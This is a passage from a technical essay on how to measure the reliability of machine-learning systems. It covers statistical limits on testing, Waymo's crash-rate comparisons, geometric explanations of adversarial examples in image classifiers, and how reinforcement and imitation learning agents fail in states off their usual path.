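Anyone who wants to judge a system by λ has to find out what λ is. The direct method is to draw n inputs from the operational distribution, run the system on them and count the failures. If the true failure rate is λ, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − λ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, so λ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

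If a system passes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of n passes in a row would have been less than 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who may read a report of zero complications as evidence of zero risk. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

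To show that a system fails at most once in a thousand inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show that it fails at most once in ten million, the tester needs about 30 million. If a person has to check each answer and takes five seconds to do it, 30 million checks would take about 21 years of full-time work.

These are minimum figures. A single failure during the tests raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the tester needs about 4,700 tests to support the claim of one in a thousand. A system that only just meets that claim will usually fail at least once in 3,000 tests. A system needs a true failure rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of getting through them without a failure.

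The rule also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use, and that neither the distribution nor the system changes. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that successive inputs are independent in their own reliability calculations. This assumption is easy to violate. A car's camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but these all show the same stretch of road, so they are worth far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

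Changing conditions are just as common a problem. In a 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor called assumptions that conditions stay constant "normally wrong" but still found it useful to calculate how much evidence a claim would need under them. If a claim's supporters lack the evidence it would need even if nothing changed, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

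Software engineers ran into these limits long before neural networks became common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program can conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. They calculated the probability that it will run for another t hours without one as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

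After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A commonly quoted requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same rule, a system would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule this out only by running the program for a long time again. Developers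 may retrain a neural network every few months, and each new version may likewise have new faults.

Rare faults can support either side of the argument. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. The owner of a single machine could sensibly ignore such a fault. But if 10,000 machines run the same program, each such fault will cause about two errors a year, and testers have almost no chance of finding it beforehand.

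Test results are not the only grounds for confidence in a system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, which justify some confidence before it drives a mile. Littlewood and Strigini had considered this kind of evidence and thought it helped only modestly. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all eight of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will succeed, which is far below the confidence an aircraft requires. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a similar caution in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, which recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

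The most serious objection to judging systems only by the inputs they meet is that, where failures have to be extremely rare, no feasible sample can show that λ is low enough, even if λ is the right quantity to care about. This strengthens the case for certificates, which add evidence that sampling cannot supply.

However, proving local guarantees on a sample still leaves statistical uncertainty about future inputs. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 inputs at random and prove that the network is locally correct around every one. By the rule of 3/n, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in a thousand future inputs lack this property. Certifying each new input as it arrives would not remove the uncertainty, because a stable answer can still be wrong. Any claim about a system's performance on future inputs therefore needs either a very large sample or further assumptions.

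Many applications also do not need such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. For systems like this, sampling can provide enough evidence in a reasonable time.

### Driverless cars as a test of the approach

Human drivers crash often enough to give a usable benchmark for autonomous cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they meet it. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would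 take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%.

Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that the cars matched human drivers on that measure. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

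Google's project later became Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
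|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault. The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end collisions, it had 88, compared with an expected 169.

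Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed work such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark comes from police records. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures because people do not report every crash. The analysis leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven too little so far, and does not adjust for the time of day. The cities have little snow, so the results don't measure how well the cars drive in snow.

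The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would normally have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

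These differences between cities fit Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a system's reliability always depends on its environment. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The company has also changed its software and added cities, so its 271.3 million miles cover different versions of the system and different driving conditions. Those miles are good evidence of how reliable the service has been, but weaker evidence of how reliable it will be after the next software release or during its first winter in a snowy city.

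There is not yet enough evidence to draw a conclusion about deaths. Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The public also bore the risk while this evidence accumulated, because the cars were already carrying passengers. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

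These crash rates describe a whole system. A Waymo car combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so one sensor can often make up for another's mistake. If the camera software misreads a stop sign in one frame, later frames, the other sensors and a stored map can all correct the error. The car can also ask a remote employee for help in unusual situations. A car could therefore have a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles even if its image classifier made mistakes every hour. Gilmer and colleagues recommended considering this kind of protection outside the classifier, and gave the example of the iPhone, which checks a depth map and a heat image of its owner's face as well as an ordinary picture.

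## Why accurate image classifiers have errors close by

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that barely visible changes to an image could cause a network to misclassify it. Their search for such changes was only approximate, but it found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. At the time, researchers commonly assumed that a network accurate on new photographs would also be accurate on tiny variations of them.

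These errors often recur in networks trained on different images. The researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered test images to fool one network, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and tested the other network on the results. The second network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with only 2.7% of images altered by random noise of the same size.

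Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors may be extremely rare but lie close to almost every input, much as fractions lie close to every point on a line even though a randomly drawn point has zero probability of being one. The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's scores change continuously, so a wrong label that clearly wins at one point also wins in some small region around it. But the guess still amounts to a high-dimensional version of the pinhole classifier, in which nearby errors are a separate defect, unrelated to the mistakes a classifier makes in ordinary use. Alternatively, nearby errors could be the closest parts of large regions of ordinary error.

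### How errors in noise predict the distance

Ford and colleagues argued that the regions are large. They started from the less surprising fact that image classifiers make mistakes on visibly noisy pictures even without an attacker. Take a correctly classified image x₀ and add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n color values. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, assuming that noise never changes the true label.

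Now suppose the classifier is linear, so that its boundary is flat and the errors fill the whole half of the space beyond it. Call the distance from x₀ to the boundary D. A noisy copy is an error if the noise carries it more than D toward the boundary. Movement in any single direction is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however large n is. Therefore

μ = Φ(−D/σ), so D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

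If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A typical noisy copy is much farther from x₀, at about σ√n, because the noise in all n values adds to the distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with n = 3,072, that is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. With n = 3, it would be only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. An attacker can reach the error with a much smaller change than the noise makes, because the whole change can go in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary, while the noise is spread over all 3,072 directions.

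Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away very slowly:

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then compared the distance the formula predicted with the distance to the closest error an attack could find. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the measured distance was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. An attack can miss the closest error, so all the measured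 distances are upper limits on the true ones.

The formula's predictions are less accurate for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the attack found a "frog" at a distance of 0.159, while the paper's prediction was 0.081. (At the error rate reported in the paper, the formula gives about 0.115.) For a photograph of a panda, the attack found a "miniature poodle" at 0.189, against a prediction of 0.246, but an attack free to choose any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary were flat there, the classifier would label about 38% of the noisy copies as indris, so either it often did so or the boundary was not flat.

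The researchers also mapped the network's labels on flat slices through the input space, each containing a clean picture, an error found by adding noise and an error found by attack. In the two slices they highlight, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. This is good evidence against pinholes, at least around those pictures, although other slices look more complicated.

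Fewer nearby errors don't always mean fewer errors in noise. The digit network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel got 78.2% of digits right in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, while an ordinary network got 96.9%. When random pixels were corrupted instead, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. Digit images are almost entirely black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by treating every pixel above a certain brightness as white. This makes the network locally stable without making it more reliable in noise.

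### A limit that applies to every classifier

The distance formula holds only if the boundary is flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape, but it describes the noisy copies rather than the clean image at their center.

The oldest isoperimetric result is about fences: of all fields with a given area, a circular one needs the least fencing. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Fix the probability μ that a noisy copy lands in the error set E, then enlarge E by adding every point within ε of it. The shape that gains the least probability is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For any other shape, the gain is at least as large:

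P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Here x is a noisy copy. Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. A flat boundary is therefore the best case for robustness, and errors scattered across many small regions would be even closer. If a classifier gets 1% of copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. These limits hold for any architecture or training method as long as the error rate stays at 1%. Randomized smoothing, a method of proving local stability, uses similar mathematics.

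Ford and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with this limit, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that all five were already close to it. Networks this close to the limit can move errors much farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise, which is hard. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained in noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new ones.

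Another result may show how close noisy pictures are to errors. An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of severely noisy photographs, but only 10% of copies saved as compressed image files. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody chose the compression to fool the network.

The inequality does not limit how far errors can be from a clean picture. In principle, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean picture x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, it would get about 1% of noisy copies wrong. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x₀, so it would be only 0.17 from an error, while x₀ itself would be 5.71 from one. Real networks do not look like this, but we know that only from measurements. For clean pictures, the argument that errors in noise imply nearby errors therefore depends on the evidence that boundaries are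 roughly flat.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Noisy copies of one picture are an artificial set of inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied the same kind of reasoning to a classifier's entire input distribution, using a task simple enough to analyze exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, in a random direction from the origin and at a distance of either 1 or 1.3. The classifier has to determine which distance it is.

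A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million more. By the rule of 3/n, its error rate is therefore below one in 6.7 million with 95% confidence. A search for errors near random points on the inner sphere stayed on that sphere, so every candidate was a legitimate input with a known label. On average, it found an error 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

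In high dimensions, almost the entire surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. A cap around one pole that covers a tiny share of the surface therefore still reaches nearly to the equator, and so comes close to most points. Of all error sets of a given size, such a cap is the one farthest from a typical point. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√n, so the greatest possible average distance to an error is roughly

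−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

where μ is now the error rate on the inner sphere. With n = 500 and an error rate of one in 6.7 million, this is about 0.23. The network's 0.18 is not much lower, though the limit would be higher if the true error rate were lower still. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three different designs. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors at all.

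A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still wrong in most directions. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 numbers, one for each axis. The network makes no errors if every number is between 0.59 and 1. All 500 were in this range after training on 50 million points. After training on only one million, 325 were outside it, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, because a typical input combines all 500 axes and the deviations cancel out. Even at this error rate, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.41.

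A perfect classifier exists for this task, and enough data produced one, so nearby errors are not inevitable. But ordinary training does not necessarily keep a classifier perfect. When the researchers started the simpler network at settings with no errors and kept training it, its average loss fell, yet an attack could find errors after 1,000 steps. This can happen because training minimizes the average loss, which can fall even as the network gets worse on the rarest cases.

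This experiment is the clearest proof in the robustness dispute that a classifier can, for geometric reasons, be highly reliable and still have errors nearby. Even if its error rate were 10⁻²⁰, far lower than any real application needs, an attacker could still find a failure close to a typical input.

### Do photographs follow the theory?

Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, so errors can be farther away than if photographs were spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits by constructing an artificial error set that contained 1% of the digits, with its boundary perpendicular to the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth of the distance possible at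 an error rate of about 1%.

Later researchers looked for such favorable error sets in photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that this kind of geometry was not the only reason classifiers were vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used a better search, restricted to regions with flat boundaries. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255, it raised the best estimate of the limit that geometry places on adversarial accuracy from about 82% to more than 93%. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in a 2026 comparison reached 71%, so the shape of the data does not explain most of the remaining errors.

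No one knows how to reach the 93%. Prescott and colleagues showed that a suitable error set exists, but did not show that training could produce a classifier with those errors. Their calculation also ignores what the pictures show, so the best error set may be one that no sensible classifier would have. For this reason, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that estimates of the limit have to take labels into account.

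Dimension still seems to matter in practice. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks using three collections of pictures (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images), with each network trained at one of four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this average fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated images as the pictures grew.

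Some of this fall comes from the measure itself. The larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, so a change of the same total length is 39 times smaller by this measure. The total length of the changes needed to fool the networks grew, by a factor of about 1.3 for AI-generated images and 2.6 for food. But the distance between two different pictures grew by a factor of about 6, so errors did get closer relative to the distance between pictures.

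The best-known theorem predicting this trend does not apply to these pictures. It covers even perfect classifiers, but it assumes that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. When each class occupies so little volume, the theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images falls below zero. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the design of neural networks.

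### Nearby errors without ordinary errors

The isoperimetric arguments all start from a classifier that makes some mistakes. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived limits that apply even to a classifier with no test error, extending earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues. Suppose there are two equally common classes. Pair each input in one class with an input in the other so that as many pairs as possible are within ε of each other, and let T be the share of pairs that remain farther apart. The error rate of any classifier under attack is then at least

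½(1 − T)

Suppose two images are close together but have different correct labels. An attacker can replace either one with the other. If the classifier gives both the same label, it is already wrong about at least one of them. If it labels both correctly, the attacker can make it wrong about either image by substituting the other.

In the example of cats and dogs on a line, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, each cat between 0.45 and 0.5 can be paired with the dog 0.05 above it. Then 10% of cat-dog pairs are within ε = 0.05, so every classifier must fail on at least 5% of inputs under attack. The threshold classifier makes no ordinary errors but fails on 10% of inputs under attack.

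Dohmatob counts these failures as mistakes by comparing the output with the original input's label, but they would not count under the definition that Diochnos and colleagues recommend. The theorem is about how close the classes are to each other. In the image collections that Zhao and colleagues describe, the classes are several times too far apart for changes of the usual size to turn one photograph into another. Dohmatob also proves limits for classes whose inputs cluster around a center, but these apply only when the attacker can move an input at least the distance between the two class centers. This kind of geometry can explain failures where classes nearly touch, but not an invisible change that makes a network call a bus an ostrich.

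### Class regions that spread in almost every direction

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed that the defect lies in the networks. For each class, they considered the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. To sample a set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels, step by step, until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied, mainly with a measure called the participation ratio:

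(Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

Here vᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th of n perpendicular directions, chosen so that variations along different directions are uncorrelated. The ratio is 1 if the samples all lie on one line and n if they vary equally in all n directions.

| Network | Dimensions of the input | Dimensions of a class's input set | Dimensions of real photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
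| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption, so the researchers used a high matching score in place of 90% confidence. The set of images that scored high for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Samples from both sets look like noise to a person.

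Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in almost every direction fills so much of the input space that any picture must be close to it. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6 to the average squared distance from a random point, so these directions contribute

(D − d)/6

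For CIFAR-10, the total is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when d equals D. Two random points in the space are about 512 apart by the same measure.

The explanation predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional class sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained for robustness, dimension had a clear negative correlation with adversarial accuracy, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend. In a CIFAR-10 network with 43% adversarial accuracy, the class sets still had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, and images sampled from them looked like noise. In one with 71%, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had 140, 133 and 80 dimensions, and images sampled from them were recognizable.

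The correlation does not establish the cause. Adversarial training might make errors more distant and also narrow the class sets, without one effect causing the other. The ellipsoid model also does not reach distances as small as those in adversarial attacks. Its smallest squared distance is about 50, while an attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves the image a squared distance of only about 3.

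The sampling is also a problem. If a network already labels images close to random noise as cats, the search stops almost where it started, and the samples keep the very high dimension of the noise. The researchers report a second correlation, between a set's dimension and its distance from random noise, but the two measurements are not independent because they come from the same searches. However, the distance from real photographs, measured for one class, closely followed the distance from noise across networks, which helps the argument.

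Finally, the comparison with human perception is uneven because it represents human perception with photographs from a data set, which do not include everything a person would confidently call a cat. The main finding still holds, because these networks confidently classify random noise as cats, and people do not see cats in it.

### What the explanations imply for the dispute

If Ford and colleagues are right, nearby errors follow from errors in Gaussian noise and are not a separate defect. Nor do they indicate low reliability in use, since λ includes errors in noise only if noisy pictures are part of the operational distribution. A company whose cameras work in the dark should care about both kinds of error. It can start by measuring errors in noise, which is much easier than searching for the worst perturbation. It should not assume that fixing nearby errors will fix other errors too. Adversarial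 training made the CIFAR-10 network better in noise but cut its accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

The spheres experiment partly supports people who judge systems by reliability, because it shows that a classifier can be good at its task and still have errors nearby. It also supports Goodfellow's security argument, because a search easily found an error too rare for any test to reveal. In that task, the practical choice is between eliminating errors completely and accepting that some will be close.

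The measurements on photographs weaken the case that local stability is impossible. For changes of 8/255, the known geometric limits allow much better classifiers than anyone has trained. Dohmatob's result adds the condition that the changes must be too small to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

Nearby errors do reveal a separate defect if Salvatore and colleagues are right, or if networks rely on fragile predictive features. A network that confidently labels noise as a cat has learned something other than what cats look like. It may still make no mistakes on ordinary photographs, so λ can be very low. The defect matters on unfamiliar inputs, because the network's confidence gives no warning that they are outside the range of its training.

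## Reinforcement learning agents that fail just off their usual path

Unlike an image classifier's outputs, an agent's actions partly determine its later inputs. A chess program that always opens the same way encounters only a few of the kinds of position that arise in chess, so a high win rate doesn't show whether it plays well in general or only in those positions.

An agent's error rate therefore depends on its policy in two ways. The rate is the integral for λ again, with bad actions as the errors and with d_π(s), the probability that policy π leads to state s, in place of p:

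∫ I(s) d_π(s) ds

The agent can lower this number by acting well in more states or by avoiding the states where it acts badly. Avoidance can be sensible, as when a driver stays home on icy days, but it protects the agent only while nothing pushes it off its usual path.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues, who ran the Amidar experiment, sorted an agent's valid states by how the agent could reach them, if at all. A state is valid if the rules of the environment still determine what happens next, so an odd arrangement of game pieces qualifies but a screen of random pixels does not. A valid state is on-policy if the agent has more than a tiny chance of reaching it from the usual start by following its own policy, off-policy if only other policies lead there, and unreachable if no policy does.

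Their simplest example is a grid on which the agent must move right at every step and can choose only whether to move up or down as well. It can never reach the upper left corner from its usual starting square. But it could reach the goal if placed in that corner, so starting it there is a fair test of whether it will.

In each kind of state, Witty and colleagues ask for two things:

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β

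Here v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect from state s onward, v_π(s) is what it actually collects on average, and v\*(s) is the most any policy could collect. The agent has to predict its reward accurately and come close to the best possible result. For off-policy and unreachable states, the same must hold whichever action the agent takes first.

Most evaluations test only on-policy states, which Witty and colleagues consider the weakest test. An agent that stored a separate value for every state in a table could pass it, and could also pass in off-policy states if it had visited all of them in training. Few people would say that such an agent had generalized from its experience. Unreachable states are also useful to outside evaluators, who often do not know what an agent did in training but can be sure it never visited those states.

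### The altered boards of Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player runs along the lines of a grid, earns reward the first time it covers each segment, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. Every game starts the same way and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent could score well by repeating one memorized route. To test whether agents had learned more than a route, Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game that let them alter the board before play began.

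They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from screen pixels how much reward each action will bring. Its score stopped rising after about 50 million actions. They tested this agent on five kinds of altered board. For each kind, they also trained a control agent on boards altered in the same way, to see how much reward was still available.

| Change to the board | Control agent's reward, relative to the original agent on the usual board |
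|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four line segments filled in | 77% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |

The original agent did worst when segments were already filled in or it started in a random place. It mostly stood still, and often lost without covering any segments. A harder task cannot explain this, because the control agents still earned 77% and 90% of the usual reward on such boards. The task itself therefore accounts for average losses of at most 23% and 10%, whereas the original agent lost about nine tenths of its reward in the researchers' main example, where only one segment was filled in.

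The control for removed enemies is less useful. The control agent earned only 14% of the usual reward, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier. Its training most likely went badly, and if so, its score is a poor measure of what was possible.

The original agent's estimates of its future reward were no help in predicting its failures. On the usual board, the errors were small, and the estimates were too high about as often as too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimates were consistently too high, most of all where the agent earned least. The network's internal activity was more informative. Witty and colleagues compared the last layer's response to each altered board with its responses during training, and the agent failed worst on the boards that produced the responses least like any from training. An operator might be able to use that difference to detect likely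 failures.

The researchers also tried to train better agents. More training on the usual game slightly lowered scores on altered boards, while a smaller network raised them. Beginning each training game with 50 random actions helped most. The resulting agent earned nearly twice as much reward as the original on all five kinds of altered board and when it took over games that people had begun. With one enemy moved, its reward came close to the control agent's.

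Random opening actions can lead only to reachable states, so the improvement in unreachable states came from practice in a wider range of reachable ones. However, the score was very low to begin with and was still low after doubling. The 2018 study also covers only one game and one type of network.

### Whether failure in an unreachable state is a fault

The error-rate formula assigns zero weight to a state that no policy can reach, so someone who only wants a high score in the standard game has no reason to fix failures in such states.

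But a state is unreachable only relative to a starting point and a set of rules, which programmers can fix in a simulator but not on a street. Witty and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trained on ordinary road surfaces and then has to cross newly laid asphalt. No action by the car could have produced that surface during training, but a road crew can lay it overnight. A developer who expects such changes has a reason to test unreachable states even if only the error rate matters, because those states may soon be part of the operational distribution.

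Filling in a segment in advance leaves the player at least as close to finishing the level, so a person who understood the aim of the game would barely notice the difference. The agent fails after this change, so its high score is poor evidence that it has learned to play Amidar, though still good evidence that it can earn that score from the standard start. Whether the failure is a fault depends on which of these two abilities its developers have claimed.

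Failures in off-policy states are harder to excuse because a single unusual action can lead to one. This can happen when a wheel slips, a command arrives late, or a human driver hands over control mid-turn. To create such states, Witty and colleagues had the agent take over from one of four human players or from another agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game. The agent coped better than on the altered boards but still overestimated how well it would do. Some of these states will occur in use, so any evaluation based on the inputs a system meets should include them.

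### How slips add up

How much off-policy states matter depends on how often an agent slips and whether it can recover. Researchers have worked this out exactly for imitation learning. A teacher, such as a human driver, demonstrates a task, and the learner trains on the states the teacher visited, with the teacher's action in each as the correct label. Suppose the trained learner chooses the teacher's action in 99.9% of those states. How well will it drive on its own?

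Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two answers, which depend on where the errors were measured. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. The teacher's policy is π\*. If the learner's average error rate is ε on the teacher's states, then

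J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in an earlier paper. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100.

A learner can actually do this badly. For example, it might have a 10% chance of erring on the first step and make no other mistakes on the teacher's path, which gives an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If it errs, it enters states that no demonstration covered, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. One run in ten would then contain 100 mistakes, for an average of 10 per run. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the steps, a learner that never recovers makes about 4.9 mistakes per run on average, and this number still grows roughly with the square of T.

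The other bound applies if ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues imagine the learner acting for the first few steps and the teacher finishing the task. Postponing the handover by one step adds at most u, and only if the learner errs at that step. Adding this up over all T steps gives uTε. If the cost counts errors, u is at most 1, and the extra cost is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

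The learner that errs on the first step has an error rate of 0.001 on the teacher's states but 0.1 on its own, because in one run out of ten it gets everything wrong. Putting 0.1 into the second formula gives 10 again, so the hundredfold difference between 10 and 0.1 does not mean that measuring the same learner differently improves it. Measuring errors on the learner's own states is useful because the problem then shows up in the test result.

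The second bound also depends on how easily the teacher can recover from a mistake. If recovery takes about five penalized steps, u is about 5 and the bound rises to 0.5. If one wrong action drives the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

Ross and colleagues used the same idea to train learners, in a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

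1. Train a first policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.

This teaches the learner to recover from its own mistakes. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The method did better than earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, but it needs a teacher who can say what to do in states the teacher would never have entered.

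This theory supports judging an agent by the inputs it actually receives. Under the second bound, an agent that rarely errs in the states it visits performs about as well as the teacher over the whole task, provided that single errors are not disastrous. The bound doesn't require the agent to be stable in a norm ball or competent in states it can't reach.

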